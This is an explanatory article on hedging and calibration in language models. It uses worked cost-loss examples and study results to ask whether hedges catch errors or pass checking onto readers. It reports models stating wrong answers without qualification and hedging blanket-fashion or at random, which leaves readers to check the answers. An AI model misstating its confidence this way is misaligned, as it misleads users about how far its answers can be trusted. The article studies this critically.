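# Hedged or assertive: whether language models that express more uncertainty cause fewer errors or leave the checking to users

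## What it means for a language model to hedge, assert or decline

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They get some factual questions wrong, and their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. A hedge is wording that lowers the stated certainty of a claim, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". Since about 2020 researchers have tried to make models hedge when they are likely to be wrong. Whether this reduces errors, or only leaves readers to find them, is still in dispute.

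*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) used the question "What is the capital of Palau?" in an experiment on how people interpret a chatbot's wording. The right answer is Ngerulmud, but Koror is the natural mistake because it is the country's largest town and was the seat of government until 2006. Suppose a model leans towards Koror.

An assertion is a claim without qualification, such as "The capital of Palau is Koror." Readers take it as confident even though it doesn't state any confidence. In the basic version of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, 25 participants saw only a question and the opening words of a reply. They relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on openings that expressed certainty.

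If a language model is asked for the capital of Palau and answers "I'm not sure, but I think it's Koror", it has still given a wrong answer, but without assuring the user that it is right. An answer of "Koror, 60% confidence" can be tested, but only alongside many others. About sixty of every hundred answers given at that confidence should be right, so a single wrong one doesn't refute the figure. The model can also report that sources disagree, as in "An older atlas gives Koror; the government's website gives Ngerulmud." This leaves the choice to the reader, but the reply can still be wrong by misreporting a source or inventing the disagreement. The model can also abstain by answering "I don't know". This makes no claim about Palau and so can't be wrong about Palau, but it implies that the model doesn't have the answer, which is false if the model would have given the right one when pressed.

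### The dispute

The case for hedging is that people ask about things they do not know, so they are badly placed to catch a wrong answer that looks like a right one. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) argue in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that if a model's stated confidence is accurate, users know how much to trust each statement. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, compare the model with a doctor, whom patients trust for separating a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than for knowing everything. They would reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, meaning wrong claims stated without qualification.

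The argument against hedging is that it doesn't correct the error, since "I think it's Koror" is as wrong as "it's Koror". It gives the model, or the company behind it, an excuse and leaves the reader to check the answer, which is often the work she used the model to avoid. Yona and colleagues raise a version of this objection themselves, that constant hedging creates friction and can look like incompetence. They reply that a hedge can flag a single date or line of code without holding the reader up.

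When a reply opened with doubt, participants in Zhou and colleagues' study chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. This checking protects users if the doubtful answers are the wrong ones, but if the hedges fall at random, it is mostly wasted effort and the errors in unhedged answers are no more likely to be caught.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, answers given at 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time. A model that attaches "60% sure" to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but users can't tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. Yona and colleagues use this example to distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Blanket hedging, which attaches the same verbal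 qualification to every answer, fails in the same way.

A second model also answers ten questions and gets six right, but it gives 80% confidence to five answers, of which four are right, and 40% to the other five, of which two are right. Like the first model, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence also helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting a tie as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 of them and ties in 10, so the AUROC is 17/24, or about 0.71. The first model, which gives every answer 60% confidence, ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance. A model that gives every right answer higher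 confidence than every wrong one scores 1. Published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues.

Discrimination does not guarantee calibration either. If the second model wrote 99% instead of 80%, and 95% instead of 40%, its AUROC would still be 0.71, but its average confidence would be 97%, far above its accuracy of 60%.

In real systems, too, one measure can improve while the other worsens. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) converted the wording of several models' answers into confidence scores. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, gets only about 20% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA right. On that set, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.48 and its AUROC was 0.76. On NQ-Open, an easier set, the gap shrank to 0.25, but the AUROC fell to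 0.54, barely better than chance. Abstentions may explain part of the SimpleQA result, since Tao and colleagues counted "I don't know" as zero confidence when computing the AUROC but excluded it from the calibration score.

Discrimination also makes declining worthwhile. Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. If the second model declines the five questions on which its confidence is 40%, coverage falls from 100% to 50% and selective risk falls from 40% to 20%, but users lose two right answers. The model that always gives 60% confidence would have to choose which questions to decline at random, so declining half of them would leave its selective risk at about 40%.

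### Written, stated confidently, believed

"Fewer errors" can mean fewer wrong claims written, fewer wrong claims stated confidently, or fewer wrong claims believed. The second model's ten questions show how much these counts differ. In the table, a careful reader believes assertions and correctly checks every hedged answer, while a hurried reader believes everything the model writes.

| What the model does | Wrong claims written | Wrong claims stated confidently | Believed by a careful reader | Believed by a hurried reader |
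|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asserts all ten | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hedges all ten | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Hedges the five at 40% | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Declines the five at 40% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Hedging does not change the number of wrong claims a model writes. In this example, only declining to answer does, although knowing more would too. The number of wrong claims stated confidently falls with any hedging and reaches zero when the model hedges everything, so a drop in confident errors is weak evidence on its own that a model has improved. The number of false beliefs depends on the reader. When everything is hedged, a careful reader goes from four false beliefs to none, but she has to make ten checks. Five checks leave her with one false belief. A hurried reader gains nothing from any hedge. Accepting a system's wrong answer is called overreliance, and only experiments on people can measure it.

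### Where the idea came from

The phrase "linguistic calibration" goes back to *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020; final version 2022). They asked BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot built for small talk, trivia questions and had people mark each reply for correctness and for how confident it sounded. The bot was right 4.8% of the time. When asked whether a kilogram of feathers or a kilogram of stone is heavier, it chose feathers, "because they are heavier than a kilogram of any other material."

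In their remedy, a small network called the calibrator estimated the chance that the bot's answer was right. A retrained version of the bot then used that estimate to rewrite the answer in a confident or doubtful tone, with the aim of keeping the content the same. The share of confident answers that were right rose from 13.7% to 38.9%.

Over 3,793 test questions, confident answers fell from 1,062 to 72. By calculation, confident wrong answers fell from about 917 to 44, and confident right answers from about 145 to 28. Overall accuracy went from 4.8% to 5.1%, which was not a statistically significant change. So the bot gave about as many failed answers as before but stated far fewer of them confidently. Nobody measured how many a reader would have believed. Mielke and colleagues acknowledged that better calibration does not address low accuracy, and said they aimed to make such problems more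 transparent.

Lin and colleagues then trained GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model, to state confidence in its own answers. To their knowledge, this was the first time anyone had shown a model doing so in natural language with calibrated results. They used arithmetic because GPT-3's strengths there differ so much from people's that copying human expressions of doubt would not help. Each of about 10,000 training examples paired a question and GPT-3's own answer with a confidence label, set by how often GPT-3 got that type of question right. The label could be a number or one of five words.

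Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to predict its own success on addition and subtraction, then tested it on questions with several correct answers, such as naming any prime below 208. The squared error of its predictions was 22.0, against 34.1 for a constant guess (lower is better). On multiplication and division it did no better than the constant guess, 15.5 against 15.3. The learned confidence carried over to new material only in part. The researchers held GPT-3's answers fixed throughout and scored only the confidence, so its errors did not change.

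Later work changed the standard for judging a model's expressed confidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method by Band and colleagues that trains a model to give confidence estimates from which readers can make their own calibrated predictions. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) instead asked whether a model's wording matches its own behaviour.

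Their approach compares the model's intrinsic confidence with its decisiveness. To measure intrinsic confidence, they ask the model the same question 20 more times and take the share of answers that do not contradict the first. If the first answer is Koror, and 12 of the 20 agree while 8 give Ngerulmud, intrinsic confidence in Koror is 0.6. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. A flat "It's Koror" might score 1 and a mild hedge 0.6. Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two measures across claims, so the flat answer scores 0.6 and the hedged one scores 1. Hedging a claim on which all 20 answers agree also lowers faithfulness.

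Faithful hedging in this sense does not guarantee that an answer is true. If a model answers Koror 20 times out of 20, its intrinsic confidence is 1, so asserting Koror without a hedge is fully faithful even though the answer is wrong.

### How likely is "likely"?

How decisive a statement sounds depends on the reader, and readers disagree about what the words mean. In 1951, an official American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent (1964) recalls telling a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack. The official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

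Kent proposed a fixed scale, on which "probable" meant about 75%, give or take 12 points. Colleagues resisted, and he suspected that they liked phrases such as "may well" because a writer could "say something without saying it, in short fudge it." Kent was making the complaint, now also made about chatbots, that a hedge excuses its author.

People agree more on the meaning of some hedging words than others. In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts most often read "probably" as 75%, and 90% of them came within ten points of that, though the significant range ran from 50% to 90%. They most often read "likely" as 70%, with 83% within ten points. They agreed less on "possibly", which they most often read as 50%. Only 53% of them came near that figure, and the range ran from 10% to 80%.

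Wark's respondents shared a profession, which presumably helped them agree. Among people in general, the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* gives the example of one reader who takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another who takes it to mean at least 75%. Official scales also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" covers 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% for NATO. Studies of the IPCC's wording, reviewed in the food authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, found that readers' numbers matched the IPCC's scale poorly, and only slightly better when the scale was printed next to the text. Readers' numbers were also too low for high probabilities and too high for low ones.

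Language models learned words such as "unlikely" and "possible" from human text, and the numbers they give for these words are close to the human averages. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put a number on 11 such expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They differed most from people on "possible", which they put at about 51 on average, compared with about 37 for people.

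A model that can define a hedging word may still use it poorly. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of sampled probabilities and had them choose a description for each. The models usually made the same choice for the same input, but their choices matched the probabilities poorly. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, scored the hedges in models' own answers by the values that people attach to those words. In seven of eight tests, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. In the eighth, which tested GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tended to be worded more confidently than right ones.

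## When a hedge helps the reader and when it only passes on the work

A person who gets an answer from a language model can believe it or check it. Checking takes her c in time and effort, and acting on a wrong answer loses her L in the same units. Suppose for now that a check always finds the error. If the chance that the answer is wrong is p, she loses pL on average by believing it and c by checking it, whatever she finds. She should therefore check when p is greater than c/L. If a check takes five minutes and a mistake would waste twenty, she should check any answer that is more than 25% likely to be wrong.

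In this setting, pL is what decision theorists call the expected value of perfect information, the average gain from learning the truth before acting. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a study of when people ask a question instead of acting, takes the idea from Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). A hedge can change only the reader's estimate of p, not c or L. It can raise that estimate for hedged answers and, if the hedges are well placed, lower it for the others.

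A related rule comes from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970), which derived the best way for a pattern-recognition system to decide when to reject a case instead of classifying it. In the two-class version set out in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection a penalty of c, and the system should reject a case when its best guess has at least a chance c of being wrong. If c is 0.2, it should classify only when one class is more than 80% likely. Whether that likelihood is 88% or 96% makes no difference to the decision, which suggests that a hedge can be useful without a number. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) adds that the penalty for a rejection has to be larger than for a correct prediction and smaller than for an error. Chow's rule takes the rejection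 penalty as given, regardless of who bears it, and in the case of a hedge that is the reader.

Weather forecasters have used the same arithmetic since the early twentieth century. Someone who uses a forecast can pay C to protect herself against ice or rain that would otherwise cost her L. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, shows that with reliable forecasts she should protect herself whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. His results also apply to hedges if checking an answer takes the place of the protective action.

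Real readers follow the rule only loosely. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) found in maze experiments that overreliance fell when checking became easier or when right answers paid more. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) found that showing a model's uncertainty did not reliably make people's answers more accurate. The model is therefore best read as describing what hedges could do for a sensible reader.

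### One hundred answers, twenty-five of them wrong

Suppose 25 of 100 answers are wrong, with c = 1 and L = 4. An error rate of this size is realistic for difficult questions. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had people check the claims in eleven models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Of the claims the checkers could settle, 21% were wrong.

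Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 25 of them wrong, and believing a wrong answer is four times as bad for the reader as checking an answer. Without hedges, she does equally badly by believing everything (25 × 4 = 100) or checking everything (100 × 1 = 100), and she can't do better. Hedging every answer doesn't change this, because each answer is still 25% likely to be wrong and she has no reason to check one before another. It might help a reader who had thought the model infallible, but a single notice at the top of the page would help as much.

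The example of a weak hedge uses rates from *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026), which found that five models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The example assumes that 25% of answers are wrong, although those models had a higher error rate. Out of 100 answers, about six wrong and eight right ones carry a hedge. A hedged answer is wrong 43% of the time and an unhedged one 22%. The reader checks the hedged answers and believes the rest, which include 18.8 errors. If each check counts as 1 and each error she believes counts as 4, the checks add 14.5 and the errors add 75.3, for a total loss of about 90.

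In this example, good hedges fall on 20 of the 25 wrong answers and 20 of the right ones. A user who checks only the hedged answers makes 40 checks and believes 5 errors. Each believed error counts as much as four checks, so her total is 40 + 20 = 60. Half of her checks find no error, and she may feel that the model wasted her time, but her total would be 100 without the hedges. If the hedges fell on exactly the 25 wrong answers, her total would be 25.

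| Hedging | Wrong answers written | Checks | Wrong answers believed | Reader's total cost | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or blanket, reader believes all | 25 | 0 | 25 | 100 | 0.5 |
| None or blanket, reader checks all | 25 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |
| Weak | 25 | 14.5 | 18.8 | 90 | 0.57 |
| Good | 25 | 40 | 5 | 60 | 0.77 |
| Perfect | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 1 |

The differences in cost come entirely from discrimination. Let H be the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and F the share of right answers that do. Draw one wrong answer and one right answer at random. The hedge separates them correctly if it falls on the wrong one alone, which happens with probability H(1 − F). They tie if both carry a hedge or neither does, with probability HF + (1 − H)(1 − F), and a tie counts as half. Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

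AUROC = ½ + ½(H − F).

For the weak hedge, H − F is 0.136 and the AUROC is 0.57, close to the 0.56 that Sadi and colleagues measured on a three-level scale of wording. For the good hedge, H − F is 0.80 − 0.27 = 0.53 and the AUROC is 0.77, near the middle of the 0.70 to 0.85 range that Yona and colleagues reported for models' confidence scores. Current models could therefore offer roughly the good hedge if their wording carried the information in those scores.

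Richardson measures a forecast's value as its saving divided by the saving from a perfect forecast. He shows that this share is highest for users whose ratio of protection cost to avoidable loss (C/L) equals the frequency of the event, and that its maximum is the hit rate minus the false alarm rate (H − F). The example is at that maximum because c/L and the error rate are both 25%. Perfect hedges save 75, good ones save 40 (53% of that), and weak ones save about 10 (14%).

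### What the stakes change

A reader at the peak is undecided between believing everything and checking everything, so any information about individual answers helps her. Readers with more or less at stake gain less. Half of the answers with a good hedge are wrong, so they are worth checking only if L is more than twice c. Of the 60 answers without one, 5 are wrong, so they are worth believing only if L is less than twelve times c. The good hedge therefore changes the best policy only when L/c is between 2 and 12, and the weak hedge only when it is between about 2.3 and 4.5. Below a hedge's range the reader should believe every answer, and above it she should check every answer.

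*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives the general conditions for any yes/no warning. They depend on φ = [r/(1 − r)] × [(1 − s)/s], where r is c/L and s is the share of answers that are wrong. Checking only the hedged answers costs less than believing everything if H/F > φ, and less than checking everything if (1 − H)/(1 − F) < φ. For the good hedge, the two ratios are 3 and 0.27, which give the limits of 2 and 12.

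Inside the range, the same hedges add checking for some readers and reduce it for others. If L is 3, a reader without hedges believes every answer, and her total is 75. Good hedges lead her to check 40 answers, which cuts the errors she believes from 25 to 5 and her total to 55. If L is 8, a reader without hedges checks every answer, and her total is 100. Good hedges cut her checks to 40 because she stops checking the answers without a hedge. She now believes 5 errors that she would have caught, but her total still falls to 80. The complaint that hedging makes work for the reader therefore applies only to the one with less at stake, who believes fewer errors in return.

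Richardson lists some cost-loss ratios from studies of weather forecast users: 0.125 for gritting winter roads, 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards. The stakes are the inverses of these ratios, so they are 8, about 33, and 20 to 50. For an event as common as the errors here, a warning that performed like the good hedge would be worth having only for the road-gritters, and one that performed like the weak hedge would be useless to all three. Similar figures for questions to chatbots would be hard to collect, because the same question can be idle curiosity for one person and a medical decision for another.

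This makes it difficult to choose when a model should hedge. In the weather case, Richardson points out that nobody can set a suitable threshold without knowing the user's cost-loss ratio, and that probabilities serve a wider range of users than a yes/no forecast because each user can apply her own threshold. *Value of Information* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with software agents that must decide whether to ask their user a question. A fixed confidence threshold could do about as well as a method that weighed costs against benefits, but somebody had to retune it for each task and each cost. Graded wording, with "probably" for some answers and "possibly" for others, could in principle let each reader apply her own threshold, but only to the extent that she understands the words as the model uses them.

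The usefulness of hedges also changes as models become more accurate. Suppose that only 5 answers in 100 are wrong and that the good hedge still falls on 80% of the wrong answers and 27% of the right ones. Then 29 answers carry a hedge, and only 4 of them are wrong. Checking the hedged answers is worthwhile only if L/c is above 7.3, though the unhedged answers are now safe to believe up to an L/c of about 71. Everyone benefits from the fall in errors, but the hedges become less useful to people with low stakes, because most are now false alarms, and more useful to people with high stakes.

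All of this assumes that the reader wants to minimize average cost. A reader may care more about avoiding one ruinous mistake, and Stephenson shows that she should then tolerate more false alarms. In his example, where one event in thirty is harmful and protection costs a tenth of the loss, average losses are lowest when the system gives a false alarm on 8% of the harmless occasions, but the risk of very large losses is lowest at 23%.

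### When checks fail or cost too much

The example so far assumes that every check finds the error. If a check finds it only with probability d, the benefit of checking falls from pL to dpL and the threshold rises from c/L to c/(dL). *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) reports a user study in which people reached the right verdict on a claim 94% of the time when they received evidence sentence by sentence in ranked order, and 74% of the time when they received a selected set of sentences. Most of the failures were "can't decide" rather than wrong verdicts. If d is 0.74, the threshold in the example rises to 34%, and a reader without hedges should believe everything, for a total loss of 100. Good hedges reduce that to about 81, compared with 60 when every check finds the error, and weak hedges reduce it to about 96. If d is 0.94, good hedges reduce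 it to about 65.

Some claims cannot be settled by checking. Niwa and colleagues gave three professional annotators up to ten pages of vetted evidence for each claim, and 29% of the claims were still labelled "not enough information". A reader who checks by asking the model whether it is sure may do much worse. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) argues that a model's checks on itself cannot detect the errors it makes consistently. For those errors, d is close to zero, however little effort it takes to ask.

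A reader who cannot check an answer can only accept or discard it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) derives a rule for when a model should answer or abstain, and the same rule applies to this reader. If accepting a right answer gains her 1 and accepting a wrong one loses her λ, she should accept an answer only if its chance of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% when λ = 4. Only 75% of the answers are right, so without hedges she should discard all 100 and gains nothing from the model. With good hedges, 55 of the 60 unhedged answers are right. Accepting those 60 gains her 55 − (5 × 4) = 35, although she still discards 20 right answers along with the hedged errors. Weak hedges don't help her, because only 78% of the unhedged answers are right.

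Other readers could check a hedged answer but discard it instead. If a right answer is worth v, they lose, on average, v times the chance that the discarded answer was right. In the good-hedge case that chance is one half, so discarding is better than checking only when v is less than 2.

Badly placed hedges can lead users to reject more good suggestions than bad ones. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) asked people to judge an AI partner's moves in a puzzle from its description of each move. When the researchers added hedges to moves they knew were wrong, acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57% to 36%, while acceptance of right moves fell only from 79% to 74%. When the hedges instead followed the AI model's own uncertainty, which predicted errors on these moves little better than chance, acceptance of wrong moves fell from 57%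 to 50% and acceptance of right moves from 79% to 60%.

Checking also takes more effort for some people than for others. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that a fully focused annotator needed over four hours to check a text of about 400 words by hand. Finding evidence took most of that time, particularly on unfamiliar topics. *Alignment Debt* (2025) adds that checking is harder where connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive, or the best sources are behind a paywall.

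Suppose checking one answer counts as a loss of 0.5 for an expert and 3 for a novice, with L still at 4. Without hedges, the expert should check everything, for a total loss of 50. Good hedges reduce that to 40. The novice loses 100 by believing everything and 3 × 40 + 20 = 140 by checking only the hedged answers, so she should ignore the hedges, which leaves her with all 25 errors. People mostly ask about things they don't know, so the novice's position is probably the common one.

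Good hedges can help her if the model also links to sources. Suppose the links cut the effort of checking an answer from 3 to 1. Her best total is still 100 with only links or only good hedges, but it is 60 with both, because the hedges show her which answers to check and the links make those checks easier. The kind of help also matters. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes a link to the relevant document, which the reader can inspect, from an offer to find one, which doesn't yet give her anything to inspect. Pointing to the relevant passage helps too. In an experiment in *HoT* (2025), 63 students took an average of 47 seconds to judge whether a model's answer was right when the supporting facts were highlighted, and 62 seconds when they were not. *HoT* also cites evidence that models often produce misleading citations, which lead people to trust wrong answers, so a bad link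 lowers both c and d.

### When hedging shifts the burden

A hedge can give the reader more checking to do and still help her. The reader with L = 3 went from no checks to 40 and was better off overall. Hedges merely pass on the work in two cases. In the first, the checks they prompt leave the reader no better off overall than plain assertions would have. In the second, the checks help her, but the model could have done them just as reliably with less effort.

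Blanket hedging is the clearest example of hedges prompting checks that aren't worth the effort. The reader's best total stays at 100, while the company that runs the model can say that it warned her. Discriminating hedges have the same fault when the stakes are outside the range where they help. A reader who follows the c/L rule loses nothing, since she can ignore a hedge that isn't worth acting on, but a reader who checks every hedged answer can end up worse off. If L is 1.5, her total is 37.5 if she believes everything and 40 + 7.5 = 47.5 if she checks every answer that a good hedge flags. If L is 2 and the model hedges everything, checking every answer doubles her total from 50 to 100.

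The comparison should also include working without the model. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), based on interviews with users, concludes that the tool saves time only when prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the work they replace. One participant had stopped using models to find research papers because sifting out the invented ones would take "as much time or more" than finding real ones. If the reader in the example could find each answer herself with 1 unit of work, a model that never hedges or always hedges would save her nothing, while one that hedges well would save her 40 units.

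Whether the model could have checked an answer with less effort than the user depends on how much effort its own search takes. Yona and colleagues propose that a model's uncertainty should govern when it searches, so the signal behind a hedge could trigger a search instead. Suppose that each search by the model adds 0.1 to the total and finds every error. If the model searches on the 40 answers that would have carried a good hedge and corrects the errors it finds, the total is 4 for the searches and 20 for the 5 remaining errors, or 24 instead of 60. Hedging those answers would have passed on an avoidable burden of 36. The model should search on all 100 answers, because even an unhedged answer has an 8.3% chance of error and the threshold is now 0.1/4 = 2.5%. The total is then 10. Searching also reduces the number of wrong answers the model writes, which hedging cannot do.

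Machine checking looks much cheaper than human checking. Niwa and colleagues paid people about USD 7.50 per claim to check claims from scratch. Their average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking a whole answer cost about USD 85, though to a professional standard that few readers would need. *MUCH* (2025) describes a collection of claims that OpenAI's models labelled for roughly USD 50 and that would have taken people about 100 hours, at 350 claims an hour. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks the claims in a scientific manuscript against the works it cites, took a median of 11 minutes on papers with a median of about 60 claims, and spent most of that time fetching the works. These tasks differ too much for an exact ratio, and a reader has to wait while a model searches. But when a search engine can find the public facts in question, a model that hedges without looking can usually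 be accused of passing the work on to the reader.

Checking answers by search is worthwhile only if it catches enough of the errors. If searching on all 100 answers catches 80% of the errors, the total rises from 10 to 30, which is still half the total when the checks are left to the reader. But search may miss the errors that matter most. All six models that Niwa and colleagues tested were less accurate at verifying claims that directly answered the question than at verifying side details, and their scores fell when they had to find the relevant passage in longer or multiple sources.

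A well-placed hedge helps when it passes the checking to a reader who can do it more easily than the model can. She can look at her lease or recall what her doctor said, neither of which a search will find. A specialist may see at a glance that a figure is wrong. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* also argues that in high-stakes work, somebody has to understand the result and take responsibility for using it, even if the model's own checks were perfect.

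Tools can divide the work of checking into stages. *VArify* (2026) presents a system that first shows food scientists an overview of the evidence, then opens the details only where something looks doubtful. Its designers warn that verification features added naively "might transfer the load to users". They leave open whether their staged version reduces the effort of checking or only redistributes it.

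## Whether models hedge where they are wrong

A hedge saves the reader work only if it appears in wrong answers more often than in right ones. The rates for the weak hedge in the hundred-answer example come from Sadi and colleagues, who set out to test whether models hedge this way. They registered their hypotheses before scoring any answers, including that a model's answers still sound confident when they are wrong.

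### How often wrong answers carry a hedge

Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions from existing test sets. About half were general trivia and geography, and most of the rest were medical questions or questions written to draw out common falsehoods. They then wrote a second version of each question with its subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The correct answer stayed the same, so a model that answered the second version had to guess who or what the question was about.

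The researchers tested five models whose weights anyone can download (Nemotron 3 Super, Qwen3-Next, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4) on complete questions and on versions with the subject missing. The models answered 98.3% of the complete questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. When the subject was missing, they asked for clarification or declined 33.7% of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and 52.0% of those guesses were wrong.

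Two raters sorted the answers into three levels by their wording. Answers with phrases like "I think" or "might" counted as hedged, and answers with words like "definitely" counted as assertive. The middle level held plain statements and answers with mild qualifications such as "likely" or "generally". Most of the wrong answers (73.2%) were in the middle level, while 24.7% were hedged and 2.1% were assertive.

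The published percentages imply roughly these counts for the 1,169 answers that the models attempted:

| Wording | Wrong answers | Right answers | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 128 | 72 | 64.0% |
| Not hedged | 390 | 579 | 40.2% |

Hedged answers were more likely to be wrong. But a reader who checked only the 200 hedged answers would have caught 128 errors and missed 390. The AUROC for the three levels of wording was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

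Removing the subject from the questions made the models hedge more, but not more usefully. The calculated hedging rate was about 14% for complete questions and 22% for incomplete ones. Among wrong answers the rate rose from 22.3% to 27.3%, which could be due to chance, and among right answers it doubled from 8.2% to 16.4%. The models stated which subject they had assumed, or mentioned that something was missing, in only 27 of their 471 answers to incomplete questions. Yona and colleagues argue that a hedge should convey the reason for the doubt. A user who reads "It depends on what you meant" can supply the missing detail in a few words, but one who reads "I do not recall" has to look the answer up.

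The study has several limits. Sadi and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings, or with reasoning switched off, and told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged hedging. They tested no closed commercial model. Results also varied across the five models, with no hedge in 60.8% of Gemma 4's wrong answers and 82.5% of Nemotron's.

The labels are also questionable. The middle level includes "likely", so at most 75.3% of wrong answers had no softening at all. The raters at first agreed poorly about wording, with a kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but agreed completely after rereading the definitions and scoring that column again. They had also marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, and the researchers corrected 247 of these labels after an AI-assisted review. Fourteen of the questions referred to answer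 options that the models never saw.

The results from Tao and colleagues and from Duan and colleagues were also mostly better than chance, though they varied across question sets. Models tend to hedge more when they are wrong, but the tendency is often too weak to help a reader much.

### Whether the wording matches the model's own confidence

Sadi and colleagues planned to ask each question several times to see whether the answers changed, but did not. Their results therefore can't show whether the models had low confidence in their wrong answers and failed to express it, or had high confidence in them. Wording that better reflected confidence could flag the low-confidence errors, but even a model that reported its confidence perfectly would still assert the high-confidence ones.

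To tell these cases apart, researchers compare each claim's decisiveness with the model's intrinsic confidence, which they measure by asking the same question repeatedly. A second language model rates decisiveness in place of a human reader. As before, an answer's faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence across its claims.

Averaging faithfulness over all answers overstates how well a model hedges if its intrinsic confidence is usually high. Suppose a model asserts everything, so its decisiveness is always 1, and its intrinsic confidence is 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.15 on the other 10. Its average faithfulness is 0.87, although it hedged none of the ten answers that it would have contradicted most of the time. The cMFG score (conditional mean faithful generation) avoids this by averaging faithfulness within bands of intrinsic confidence and then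 weighting the bands equally. With these two bands, the model scores 0.55. With bands across the whole range from 0 to 1, a model that asserts everything scores 0.5.

Yona and colleagues say that wording unrelated to a model's confidence scores 0.5, and that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. They give this range as a summary, without reporting new measurements. It means the average gap between how sure a model sounds and how sure it is lies between 0.3 and 0.5 when every level of confidence counts equally.

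The baseline of 0.5 needs a qualification, however. If a model gives every answer the same decisiveness d, its score works out as

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2.

The cMFG score is 0.5 if the model asserts everything (d = 1), but 0.75 if it words every answer as a fifty-fifty guess (d = 0.5). Such blanket hedging gives the reader no information about any particular answer, yet it would score above the whole range reported for leading models. A low score is therefore good evidence that wording and confidence don't match, but a rise in the score is weaker evidence of improvement unless the wording also varies with the model's confidence.

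How closely a model's wording appears to match its intrinsic confidence also depends on how that confidence is measured. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared three measures on models that write out long working before they answer. The first used the model's internal activations, and the second used the probabilities it assigned to each next piece of text. For the third, they restarted the model ten times from the same point in its working and counted how often the next step agreed with the original. Across whole pieces of working, decisiveness had a correlation of 0.63 with the text probabilities but only 0.10 with the restart measure.

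Part of the difference may come from what the measures capture. Text probabilities depend on the particular words used, so they may reflect the tone of a sentence more closely than the model's confidence in its content. Scaling also affects the result. Gani and colleagues converted the text probabilities to a score between 0 and 1 by dividing by eight and cutting off anything outside the range, and they acknowledge that this can squeeze high values together.

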